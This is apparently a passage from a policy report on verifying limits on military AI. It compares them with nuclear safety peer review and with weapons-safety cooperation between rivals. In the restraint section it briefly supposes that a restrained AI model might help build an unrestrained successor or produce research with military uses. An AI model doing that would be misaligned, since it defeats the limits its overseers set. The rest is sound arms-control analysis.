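*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses whole agreements instead of single verification methods. It concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. It rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and "limited" after the same five years. Weapons are harder to check because they move around and states guard their secrets closely. Outsiders could therefore best check limits on large data centres, but those data centres may have little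 connection with the software in a drone.

Baker and colleagues also expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress on many open problems.

### Restraint without a treaty

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine what the United States could do alone to reduce the risk of a war over its AI. They worry that a rival might start a war to stop the United States from gaining an AI-based advantage large enough to threaten other countries' survival. Such an advantage may be impossible, but fear of it could still cause a war. Patell and Guest propose that the United States convince rivals it would not use such power against them. The country would keep its AI and limit only how it uses it.

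The American government could promise publicly to respect other states' sovereignty and require developers to write that principle into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. It could also give Congress more say over first strikes. Rivals could read the promises and the laws, but a government that intended to break them would also have good reason to adopt them.

A version of Patell and Guest's model with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose that dominating its rivals is worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and that either government would lose 20 in a preventive war. Spending 10 on reassurance would not show that a government is restrained, because an aggressive one would spend it too and still come out 40 ahead once it dominated. A penalty of 60 that applies only if the government breaks its promise would work, since even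 an aggressive government would then lose 10 by breaking it.

The penalty would have to exceed the value of dominance, and a dominant state might be able to ignore it. A state's intentions can also change when it gets a new president or once it gains the power.

One way to create a large penalty is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. Americans could use them remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. But a loss that looks ruinous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and an aggressive government might take the chips back by force.

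Patell and Guest also consider weapons with locks that let them fire only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would need proof that the locks worked, that nobody could spoof them, and that the United States had no unlocked weapons in reserve. A lock based on location would be simpler, because the weapon would only have to determine where it was.

Developers cannot yet make models reliably refuse forbidden requests, and a restrained model might help build an unrestrained successor. A model that refused to design weapons could still produce research with military uses. The authors don't claim their strategy is the best one. They are more hopeful if rivals are unsure whether dominance is possible or whether the United States wants it, because modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war.

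### Why testing cannot replace limits

The strongest argument for restraint is that a weapon can pass every test and still make war more likely. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile and improved their missile defences. Better testing would not have made these weapons less threatening. A country with working missile defences may hope to strike first and survive the retaliation, which gives its enemy a reason to strike even earlier. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 therefore limited the defences themselves. Certifying that American interceptors had passed their trials would have alarmed the Soviet Union more. An AI system that reliably found an enemy's missile submarines would create the same incentives to strike first.

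Limits on military AI can also protect against errors that testers miss. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, broke procedure and correctly called it a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. More testing might have caught that fault, but a machine that followed its procedure perfectly would have passed the warning on. This is a reason to keep a person in the decision even when the machine has an excellent record.

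The case against restraint rests partly on the expiry in February 2026 of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* treats the expiry as a sign of how hard it will be to get military powers to open up their AI systems. Inspectors can count missiles more easily than copies of a program, and Washington and Moscow had decades of practice at it. The expiry shows that states may decline to renew limits they know how to verify. It is not evidence that states lie about limits, since a treaty can lapse without anyone breaking it.

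Limits on military AI are also hard to verify because AI is dual-use: hospitals, companies and armies use the same chips and models. Biology has a similar problem. After decades of negotiation, the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. The paper on arms control predicts that limits on military AI will be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

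It concedes that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and points to confidence-building measures as another tool. Scher and colleagues likewise offer a staged version of their treaty, which would begin with confidence-building and transparency, then add the limits as political support grew.

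## National reports and peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is the closest working model of a certificate that covers safety alone. Governments adopted it in June 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl explosion spread radioactive material across much of Europe, and it took effect in 1996. Member states promise to run their reactors safely, to report about every three years on how they do so, and to answer other members' questions about their reports. The convention does not limit how many reactors they may build.

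### What states promise

Under the treaty, which the IAEA circulated as *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), each state must:

- pass safety laws, license its plants and inspect them (Article 7);
- give its regulator enough authority, staff and money, and separate it effectively from bodies that promote nuclear energy (Article 8);
- have each plant's safety assessed before construction and throughout its life (Article 14);
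- test emergency plans, and inform neighbouring states that an accident might affect (Article 16);
- consult those neighbours about new sites (Article 17);
- ensure that operators report significant incidents to the national regulator (Article 19).

Most duties in the Convention on Nuclear Safety oblige a state only to take "appropriate steps", and the treaty sets no technical standards, such as a height for sea walls, that a reviewer could check a plant against. National reports cover the measures a state has taken, so they describe mainly procedures. Operators must report serious incidents to their national regulator, but the convention doesn't require the regulator to tell anyone abroad. A separate 1986 treaty covers notifying other countries of accidents.

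### Why the convention covers only civil power plants

The convention applies to land-based civil nuclear power plants and the fuel and waste stores on the same sites. It leaves out research reactors, fuel factories, naval reactors and everything in a weapons programme. Jankowitsch and Flakus, two IAEA staff members, report in *International convention on nuclear safety* that the experts drafting the text agreed in May 1993 to cover only civil power plants, on the understanding that governments would later negotiate about radioactive waste.

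In *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), its submission to the Senate, the U.S. Department of State said the treaty covers only civil power plants because they pose the greatest danger, given the amount of radioactive material and stored energy they contain. That is a good reason to start with power plants but a weaker one to exclude military reactors, and several governments objected. In the conference records, which the IAEA published in a book also called *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), India and Iran asked for a treaty that covered both military and civil plants, and Egypt argued that accidents at military sites were no less dangerous. India repeated its view in a declaration when it signed, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks.

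A proposal from Finland suggests that the real obstacle to covering military activities was disclosure. Finland wanted every state to apply the convention's principles to all its nuclear activities, including military ones, but without reporting on the military ones or submitting them for review. Governments with weapons programmes could have made that pledge with almost no risk to their secrets, but their neighbours would have learned almost nothing from it.

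### Why it has no inspectors or penalties

Blix, who opened the 1994 conference as head of the IAEA, contrasted the new treaty with the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. States that had promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes had accepted international inspectors to verify the promise, whereas safety had long been mainly a national concern. The IAEA therefore sends inspectors to check that states limit themselves to peaceful uses, but only organises meetings about safety.

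Some delegations wanted stronger international oversight. Iraq proposed both a right to inspect power plants and measures against any state that failed to shut down a dangerous one. Austria wanted the IAEA to act as a regulator, and suggested that independent experts examine the national reports before governments discussed them. Neither country's proposals made it into the treaty. Brazil opposed "mandatory or punitive measures" as a threat to sovereignty, and the United States argued that detailed technical rules would intrude on national regulators. Israel and India worried about the expense of preparing and reviewing reports. India suggested that plants unlikely to harm other countries could be left to national review.

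The drafters called the Convention on Nuclear Safety an "incentive" convention. It was meant to attract states with weak regulators and improve those regulators through peer review. If two states disagree about what the treaty requires, Article 29 requires only that they consult each other at a meeting of the parties.

The delegates who spoke against stronger measures talked about sovereignty and cost, not about trust. The lack of inspectors may therefore not mean that governments thought safety promises needed less checking than promises about weapons, as the argument from shared interest would suggest. Many governments also accept foreign experts when they can choose the time and place. By 1994, IAEA teams had advised the operators of 56 plants in 27 countries by invitation.

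### The tenth review meeting, April 2026

The review process takes most of a year. The dates and figures below come from the *Summary Report* (2026), which the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety adopted at the end of their latest meeting.

| Stage | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| National reports due | 1 September 2025 | 13 parties sent none and 11 sent theirs late |
| Written questions due | 15 December 2025 | Parties asked 5,481 questions, but 33 parties asked none |
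| Answers due | 16 March 2026 | Parties answered 5,246 questions on time and 156 late, and left 79 unanswered |
| Review meeting in Vienna | 13–24 April 2026 | 87 of the 98 parties attended |

The thirteen parties that sent no report were Angola, Benin, Bolivia, Cambodia, Congo, Lebanon, Liberia, Libya, Madagascar, Mali, Moldova, Myanmar and Tunisia. None of them has a nuclear power plant, so they probably failed to report more from a lack of staff or interest than from a wish to hide something. All 37 parties with plants running, under construction or permanently shut did report, although China was late. Bangladesh is more troubling, because it is building its first plant and answered none of the questions it was asked. Iran is not a party, although it has a power reactor at Bushehr and called in 1994 for a broader treaty.

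Regulators usually write the reports with help from the companies they regulate. France's nuclear regulator, ASNR, states in *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that Électricité de France, which runs the country's power reactors, contributed to the French report. *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), from the NRC, has a section by the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Industry involvement brings in people who know the plants, but it also lets them shape what foreign readers learn.

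France filed its report on 28 August 2025. Its officials then read other countries' reports and sent questions and comments to more than 80 countries, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). France received more than 240 questions, compared with an average of about 56 per party.

During the first week in Vienna, the parties split into seven country groups, each with a mix of states that had large nuclear programmes, small ones or none. A French official chaired the group that included Ukraine, Canada, Romania, Ghana and Iceland. Each state presented its report and took further questions. The group then agreed by consensus on a review of that state.

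The findings of these reviews fall into four types. A "good practice" is a new or revised measure that other countries can learn from, and an "area of good performance" is a lesser form of praise. A "challenge" is a difficult task or weakness that the state needs to deal with. A "suggestion" is an improvement that the group thinks the state should make. In 2026 the groups gave 22 good practices, 207 areas of good performance, 164 challenges and 57 suggestions. Eight of the parties that attended gave no presentation. The other 79 received an average of about two challenges and less than one suggestion each.

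Many findings are mild. France's group identified two key issues for its regulator, both about future work: the number of licence applications arriving at once, and what position to take on running reactors beyond 60 years. The British regulator's notice, ONR (2026), lists five good practices and four areas of good performance and mentions no challenges or suggestions. Britain received five of the 22 good practices and France one, but this difference may be weak evidence about their reactors, since the parties themselves noted that different groups evaluated states by different methods.

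In the second week, all the parties negotiated the public summary, which they must adopt by consensus. The debates are confidential. Only twelve states had put their reports on the IAEA website by the time of the meeting. The IAEA posts the remaining reports 90 days after the meeting, unless the state concerned objects.

### What Japan reported before Fukushima

A major accident offers a rare chance to test national reports, because investigators see records that peer reviewers never do. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake sent a tsunami about 14 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The water knocked out the plant's power, and three reactors melted down. The parties held their fifth review meeting less than a month later, and the Japanese report they had for it dated from 2010.

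The clearest false statement in Japan's reports was that its regulatory arrangement met Article 8. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Japan made this claim partly because a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, checked the agency's work. Japan's government conceded the problem in June 2011, when it told the IAEA that it would separate the agency from the ministry. In 2012 an investigation commission appointed by Japan's parliament found collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and called the accident man-made.

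The record on tsunamis is more mixed. Japan's reports described 2006 guidelines that required plants to withstand the tsunamis they could reasonably expect, and a reassessment of existing plants under those guidelines. The reassessment was real, but the agency had let TEPCO put off finishing it for years. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could hit Fukushima Daiichi, which it had prepared for only 5.7 metres. It gave the agency this figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster, so the officials who wrote the 2010 report could not have included it. But the parliamentary commission found that the agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami above ground level at the plant could cut off all its power.

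Foreign reviewers could see which ministry Japan's regulator belonged to, since this was public. The debates are confidential, so outsiders have little evidence of how hard other states pressed Japan about this or about tsunamis. A visit would not necessarily have helped. An IAEA team that went to Japan in 2007, at the government's invitation, judged the regulator effectively independent of the ministry's energy department and suggested only that the law make this clearer.

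Japan's reports before the Fukushima accident are evidence against the view that a shared interest in safety makes safety reports accurate. Japan had no rival to deceive, and its own people suffered most from the accident. The reports gave a false picture because the plant's operator wanted to avoid expense and officials were too close to the company. International reviewers missed this because they were relying on what the operator and those officials had written.

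### The failed amendment and the Vienna Declaration

After the accident, Switzerland proposed to amend Article 18, which deals with design and construction. The amendment would have required governments to ensure that new plants could prevent accidents and, if one happened, avoid contaminating land outside the plant for years. Existing plants would have had to move towards the same goal, which would have been more expensive because rebuilding a reactor's containment is much harder than designing a better one.

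The parties met in February 2015 to consider the amendment but failed to reach consensus. The United States, one of the opponents, argued that ratification would take many years and leave some states bound by the new text and others only by the old one. The objection had some merit, but states with many old reactors also stood to pay more than states building new ones.

Instead, the parties adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which isn't legally binding. It keeps the goal for new plants. Existing plants should have regular safety assessments and whatever improvements are reasonably practicable or achievable. States agreed to cover these principles in their national reports. According to the 2026 summary, the reports "confirmed continued alignment" with the declaration, so the evidence that states were following it came from the states themselves.

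The dispute fits the objection by Downs and colleagues that governments comply easily with agreements that require little of them. When a proposal would have required costly changes, the parties replaced it with one that each government could interpret for itself.

### Russia's report on the Zaporizhzhia plant

Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022, and Russia later claimed to have annexed the region around it. In its national report for the 2026 meeting, Russia stated that the plant had come under its jurisdiction. Euratom, every European Union member except Hungary, and eleven other states condemned the claim in a joint statement published by the EU's diplomatic service, *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (EEAS, 2026).

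Under the convention, each state reports on the plants under its jurisdiction, so a state that reports on a plant also asserts authority over it. If the other parties had reviewed the Russian pages on Zaporizhzhia in the ordinary way, Russia could have cited the review as a sign that they accepted its control of the plant, even if every technical detail in the report was correct.

Britain made this objection in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026). It argued that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant and that reporting by a state that neither lawfully owned nor regulated it was "not credible", and it asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting.

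The meeting could not do so because the summary needed consensus and Russia was a party. According to the French regulator, much of the debate over the text was about Ukraine. The final version records that one unnamed state could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a plant in an armed conflict. A footnote adds that some parties disagreed about the reporting on Zaporizhzhia and refers readers to another document for their statements. Russia also gave one of the three presentations in the meeting's special session on strengthening national regulators.

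In its own report, Ukraine volunteered that it could not fulfil its safety duties, which is unusual for a state. This was probably easier to admit because the blame fell on an enemy. Ukraine's regulator could no longer enter the plant, and the joint statement lists ten articles of the convention that Russia was preventing Ukraine from meeting there, including those on inspection, staffing and emergency plans. Ukraine also asked other states 276 questions, about 5% of the total.

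The IAEA keeps its own experts at the plant, so information about its condition doesn't come only from the two governments. The experts are there under a separate arrangement, and the convention gives them no role. ENSREG and WENRA's *Statement on the safety of the Ukraine’s civil nuclear installations* (2026), from two groups of European regulators, says the seizure and the attacks on supporting infrastructure have severely undermined nuclear safety. The war made the shared interest in preventing an accident more urgent, but it also gave one side a new use for a safety report.

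### When a safety duty ends in a limit

Under Article 6, a state must review the safety of plants that already existed when it joined. It must do this as soon as possible and urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements. If it cannot bring a plant up to an acceptable level, it "should" carry out plans to shut the plant down as soon as practically possible. The timing of the shutdown may take into account the country's energy needs, the alternatives, and the social, environmental and economic effects.

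The delegates knew this might affect the older Soviet-designed reactors in central and eastern Europe, which worried Western governments. Turkey, which had no nuclear plants but had neighbours that did, wanted immediate closure whatever the economic cost. Ukraine, still running reactors at Chernobyl, wanted consideration of that cost to be compulsory. Iran warned that some states might have to close plants if foreign suppliers refused to help improve them. The final wording leaves the decision to the government that owns the plant. The State Department later told the Senate that a state "must" implement closure plans, which is firmer than the treaty's "should".

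A duty to close a faulty reactor can end a country's nuclear power programme. The test used earlier for sorting rules does not count this duty as restraint, because the state is free to build a better reactor, but the state may never do so. Lithuania's only nuclear plant, at Ignalina, had two reactors of the Chernobyl type and produced most of the country's electricity. Lithuania closed the second reactor at the end of 2009 and has not built another.

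Article 6 can also weaken a state's incentive to report honestly. A government that needs the electricity has good reason to report that its plant can be improved, and the word "practicable" gives it room to do so. A military rule that required a state to withdraw any drone it could not make reliably recallable would create a similar incentive. The state would lose little by reporting a problem that engineers might be able to fix, but if withdrawal were the only remedy, an honest report would require it to give up the weapon.

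### Whether peer review changed anything

Several governments expected to change little when they joined. Finland had compared its rules with the IAEA's draft safety principles in 1992 and concluded that it already complied with all of them. The American government told the Senate that joining would require no new legislation. Both may have been right, but if so, their later compliance is not evidence that the convention improved safety.

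The convention is more likely to have had an effect in countries with older Soviet reactors, which the State Department hoped it would encourage to strengthen their regulators. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria did close their most worrying plants, but they agreed to do so as a condition of joining the European Union, which also helped to pay for the work. Ukraine shut the last Chernobyl reactor in 2000 after Western governments promised money. The convention may have helped to define what counted as unsafe, but EU membership and money are more likely to have brought about the closures.

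The Fukushima accident led Japan to move its regulator out of the ministry in 2012. Article 8 had arguably required this reform all along, but more than a decade of peer review had not produced it.

The process may still have benefits. Officials have to review their own rules article by article every three years, and they may find gaps before anyone else asks about them. National reports must also respond to the challenges and suggestions from earlier meetings, so a state that ignores one has to explain itself. A researcher could compare the suggestions made at one meeting with what governments had done by the next, but it would be hard to tell whether they acted because of the suggestion or had already planned the change. Nobody scores the reports against an outside evaluation, as happens with some countries' health emergency scores. In 2026 the parties asked the meeting's officers to survey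 how effective the review process is, which will show what the participants think of it.

The parties are worried about participation. Their 2026 summary notes that a relatively high number of states met only some of their duties in the review, and that the presidents of the previous meetings had reported a similar problem.

### What would carry over to military AI

Armed forces could easily copy the timetable. A defence ministry could publish a report on how it tests AI systems, answer written questions from other ministries and, three years later, describe what it had changed. Even governments hostile to each other can take part in such a process. Russia and Ukraine both attended the 2026 nuclear review, as did India and Pakistan, and a Pakistani official presided.

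The convention's content would be harder to copy. It rests on safety principles that the IAEA and its members had spent more than twenty years developing from experience with similar kinds of reactor, so reviewers knew what a good answer looked like. States have no comparable agreement on how to test an AI system that selects targets or warns of an attack. Without such an agreement, each ministry could declare that it had taken appropriate steps, and the others would have little basis for disagreeing.

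Secrecy would also remove much more from the reports. Article 27 lets a state withhold national security information, which for a civil power plant covers matters such as guards and fences. For a weapon, it could cover almost everything a reviewer would want to know. The result would probably resemble Finland's 1994 proposal, in which states pledge to follow good principles in their military programmes but do not report on them.

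Reactor accidents are also much easier to notice than failures of military AI. Monitors in Sweden detected the fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident, and people around the world watched explosions at Fukushima on television. This visibility limits how long a state can maintain a false claim and lets investigators check the claim against the facts later. A failure of military AI may have no outside witnesses, and even a visible one can look like a human mistake.

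Nuclear operators have another reason to care about each other's safety that armies may lack. Blix told the 1994 conference that an accident anywhere affects public confidence in nuclear power everywhere. Germany decided to close all its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. A failure in one country's military AI might also make voters elsewhere more cautious, but that country's rivals could still welcome the failure.

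Article 8 may be the most useful part to borrow, given how little independence a defence ministry's test office often has. The Japanese case suggests that reviewers should ask for more than a description of the office's legal position. They could ask how many programmes it had delayed or stopped in the past three years, which a state could answer without identifying any weapon. A state could refuse to answer or invent a number. But a ministry that repeatedly reported zero would have to explain why its test office had never found a reason to delay or stop a programme.

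## Nuclear weapons safety help between rivals

The Convention on Nuclear Safety does not cover weapons, but governments have sometimes helped rivals guard their warheads. This help goes further than a safety report because it provides ideas, equipment or training meant to make the other side's weapons harder to steal, misuse or set off by accident. It is also the closest real equivalent to the remedy in the payoff example, in which one state gives its rival a technique that makes safety easier to achieve.

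A nuclear accident anywhere could start a war, which gives experienced states a reason to share their safety methods. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) found that the United States shared safety or security technology with Britain, France, the Soviet Union and later Russia, but withheld key techniques from China and Pakistan.

### What a permissive action link does

Nuclear engineers use "safety" for protection against accidental detonation and "security" for protection against theft and unauthorised use. One safety device senses whether a bomb is on a normal flight path, so that the bomb stays inert if it falls off a truck. Engineers can also design a warhead to be "one-point safe", meaning that it gives no significant nuclear yield if its explosive goes off at a single point, for example when a bullet hits it.

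A permissive action link, or PAL, is a security device, a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. It interrupts the circuits that arm the weapon until someone enters the right code, so a thief or disobedient officer who had the weapon could not set it off. The first PALs were electromechanical and took short codes. Later ones take longer codes and disable the weapon after repeated wrong guesses.

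Armed forces want a nuclear weapon to fire whenever its use is authorised, and only then. A lock helps prevent unauthorised use, but it could also block an authorised launch if it jammed or if an attack destroyed the headquarters that holds the code. Eisenhower had secretly delegated authority to his commanders, which made it more likely that the weapons could be fired when needed but increased the risk that someone would fire by mistake.

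By the early 1960s, American nuclear weapons were spread among NATO forces in Europe. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied nuclear weapon locks, writes that this caused worry, partly because the US government did not fully trust the French and because Greece and Turkey hated each other. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy decided to buy locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. American officers had strongly opposed the idea because they resented the suggestion that they needed locking out and feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable.

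A country can install locks on its nuclear weapons without using them. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed in 2004 that America's Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' launch codes to eight zeros to save time in a war. AMU Edge, an American Military University website, repeats the claim and wrongly states that Kennedy's order covered every American weapon. In an essay that a blogger reposted as *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013), Blair recalls that the former defence secretary Robert McNamara believed he had personally ensured that the Minuteman force had these locks.

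The Air Force later denied ever using such a code, and Bellovin (2004) objects in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair confuses PALs with other controls on use. But if Blair is right about the zeros, the minister in charge of the missiles did not know that a safeguard he had ordered was useless, and a foreign government would have had even less chance of finding out.

### What the United States told the Soviet Union

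Accounts differ on what happened next. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that the United States "developed and offered to share" the locks during the Cold War. Ding, who drew on interviews and archives, writes that the United States shared information about them with the Soviet Union in 1961–1963.

The clearest public evidence of American help is a speech that John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, gave at an arms control conference in Michigan in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. He described the American effort in general terms, and the Kennedy administration hoped that Soviet officials would take up the idea. The United States therefore shared the idea, but there is no good public evidence that it handed over a lock, its drawings or a code.

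The speech also served as a kind of safety report. Bellovin notes that the Soviets were extremely afraid of the Germans, so they had reason to want German crews to be unable to fire American bombs on their own. Washington gave up little by being honest about the locks, because it had already decided to buy them for its own purposes. But a Soviet reader could not check how many weapons had them.

The United States attached no arms limits or inspections to the information it gave the Soviet Union, and it could not see whether the Soviets used that information. Soviet engineers later built devices to block unauthorised launches. The American idea may have encouraged them, but Soviet leaders had their own reasons to stop officers from firing without orders.

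### The 1971 agreement on accidents

On 30 September 1971 the two governments signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. Each promised to:

- maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons;
- tell the other at once about an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war, and try to make the weapon harmless;
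- tell the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk;
- announce in advance any planned missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

The agreement limits no weapons and provides for no inspections. Each government decides for itself which improvements are necessary, so the promise to improve controls is hard to break, like the Convention on Nuclear Safety's duty to take "appropriate steps". The duties to notify are firmer, since each side could detect some breaches with its own satellites and radars. The United States would be unlikely to miss a missile flying towards it without notice. But a Soviet crew that dropped a warhead in a depot could have kept the accident secret, and the agreement might not have required a report.

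The talks that produced the agreement also produced the first limits on missiles and missile defences eight months later, in May 1972. This order suggests that the two governments found it easier to agree on safety than on limits. It also fits the objection by Downs and colleagues, because the safety promises required much smaller sacrifices than the limits did.

### Blankets, railcars and fences for Russia

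When the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials began to worry less about a Soviet attack and more about lost or stolen warheads. In late 1991 Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million on helping to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The programme became known as Nunn–Lugar, after its two sponsors in the Senate. Under agreements signed with Russia in 1992, the United States promised up to:

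- $5 million for armoured blankets to shield warheads from gunfire during transport;
- $15 million for equipment to respond to accidents;
- $20 million to improve the security of railcars that carried warheads;
- $50 million for containers to hold nuclear material from dismantled weapons.

The United States later paid for fences and sensors at warhead storage sites. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together directly. From 1994, a separate agreement let them exchange technical information on warhead safety and security. They focused on procedures and general techniques so that neither side had to reveal its warhead designs.

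Unlike the information about locks in the 1960s, this help was tied to limits on arms. Before a country could receive the money, the president had to certify that it was committed to conditions that included complying with arms control agreements, forgoing excessive military modernisation and helping the United States verify the destruction of weapons. Part of the money paid for destroying missiles and bombers that Russia had to give up under treaty. Limiting weapons and keeping them safe supported each other, since a state no longer has to guard a warhead it has destroyed.

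The United States also gained a right to examine how Russia used the equipment. This worked better for railcars than for equipment inside warhead depots, because Russia's defence ministry kept Americans out of many depots for years. American government auditors reported in 2003 that Russia had installed only part of the fencing it had received. The Pentagon could prove that it had delivered blankets for covering warheads in transit, but could not prove that Russia had used them on any particular warhead.

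Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, judge that the wider cooperation with Russia was instrumental in reducing the dangers from dispersed weapons and poorly guarded material. Siegfried Hecker helped create that cooperation, so he is not a neutral judge. Russia in the early 1990s was also an unusual rival because it was short of money and friendly to Washington. As relations worsened, Moscow let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and soon ended most of the remaining work on its territory.

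### Equipment that Pakistan would not show

After the September 2001 attacks, American officials feared that militants, or sympathisers inside Pakistan's armed forces, might get hold of a Pakistani nuclear weapon. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million over six years to help Pakistan guard its arsenal. The United States supplied helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment, and trained Pakistani staff.

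American officials also considered sharing PALs with Pakistan but decided against it, partly for legal reasons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids nuclear powers from helping states without nuclear weapons to acquire them. Under the treaty, only states that tested a weapon before 1967 are nuclear powers, so Pakistan legally counts as a state without nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials had doubts too, because they suspected that American PALs might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

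The United States did not make its help conditional on limits to Pakistan's arsenal, which continued to grow. It also could not find out much about how Pakistan used the equipment. Pakistani officials were reluctant to show where it had gone, because this might reveal where the weapons were. American officials could count the goggles they shipped, but they could not tell whether the soldiers wearing them were guarding warheads or fighting on the Afghan border. Pakistan has said that its warheads have code locks of its own design, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

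Pakistan's secrecy is a clear example of the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The Pakistani government wanted its weapons guarded and had accepted money to guard them, so it had little reason to fake the work. It still hid evidence of the work because it feared the United States might one day try to seize or destroy the weapons.

### The Chinese laboratories

U.S. contacts with China's weapons laboratories lasted longer than those with Pakistan but produced less help with warhead safety. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is a participant's account of the contacts with China. Hecker directed Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, from 1986 to 1997.

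In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and he took the request to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. This reading was doubtful because China had tested a bomb in 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear power under the treaty. The treaty also forbids giving anyone a nuclear weapon or control of one, but helping with locks would have done neither. American law on nuclear secrets might have been a better reason to refuse.

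China appeared to need help making its warheads safer. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues concluded that Chinese designers had concentrated on reliability and left safety mostly to handling procedures. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety and did not yet use insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by fire or impact. The Americans thought Russia might already have helped China with PALs by then.

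Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory in October 1994. His hosts told him that they needed a few more nuclear tests for safety improvements before they signed the treaty banning all tests. The laboratory carried out a test that same week without telling the visitors. According to a later history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, it was meant to demonstrate principles for more advanced warheads, which eventually allowed China to put several on one missile. Zhang dates China's first claimed success with insensitive explosives, a safety improvement, to July 1996. The hosts' explanation was therefore partly true, but it left out the military gain, which a rival would most want to know about.

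Hecker proposed that American and Chinese laboratories begin with basic science, to build trust, and include warhead safety among their first projects. The US government narrowed the plan to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and guarding nuclear material. Many officials feared Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to the nuclear and missile programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. A committee from six government bodies oversaw every contact, and the Americans lost the close ties they had begun to form with Chinese warhead designers.

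The main result was a week-long demonstration at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998. American and Chinese scientists showed officials how to combine guards, barriers and accounting for nuclear material in one system.

The contacts ended after a US House committee led by Christopher Cox accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs. An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage, but thought it had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American warheads. The panel also advised the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, because they might improve safety and help prevent the spread of weapons, but Congress and the administration ignored this advice.

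Hecker (2026) also describes the attempt to restart the cooperation. In 2004 General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's warhead research, asked for an American letter stating that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the American official in charge, could get agreement to call it legal but not beneficial. Qian would not accept less than he had asked for, partly because the accusations had hurt him too. Many Chinese people believed them and concluded that their country's weapons pioneers had succeeded by theft.

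Civilian cooperation resumed. This included work by the two countries to improve security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Hecker reports significant improvements in China's civilian nuclear complex, but he does not know how many of them the weapons complex adopted, because the Americans had lost direct contact with it. None of this help came with limits on China's arsenal, though the Americans hoped the contacts would encourage China to sign and observe the test ban.

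### Why simple ideas travel more easily

Ding explains the mixed record by the complexity of the technology. A state can share a simple device by describing it, even to an enemy. A complex one depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people cannot fully write down and that others learn by working with them. Scientists can share this knowledge without giving away secrets only if they know and trust each other well enough to judge, question by question, how much to say. Without such ties, the more experienced state withholds the technology even when it wants the other to be safer.

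Other scholars have looked at the giver's motives. A government may withhold help because helping a disliked government would be too politically damaging, or because the help might teach the recipient to build better bombs. The table compares these explanations with Ding's four cases. The dates, the classification of the technology and the outcomes are his, but the last two columns are rough judgements.

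| Recipient | Technology | Outcome | Political cost of helping | What help might teach about bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared | High | Little |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld | High, especially by 1999 | A lot |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld | High, then lower after 2001 | A lot |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared | Low at first | Little |

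The political drawbacks of helping a rival explain the Soviet case least well. Washington shared the idea of the locks with its main enemy in a period that included the Berlin and Cuban crises. These drawbacks also don't explain the Pakistani case well, because Pakistan became an American partner after September 2001 and received a great deal of equipment but still no warhead technology.

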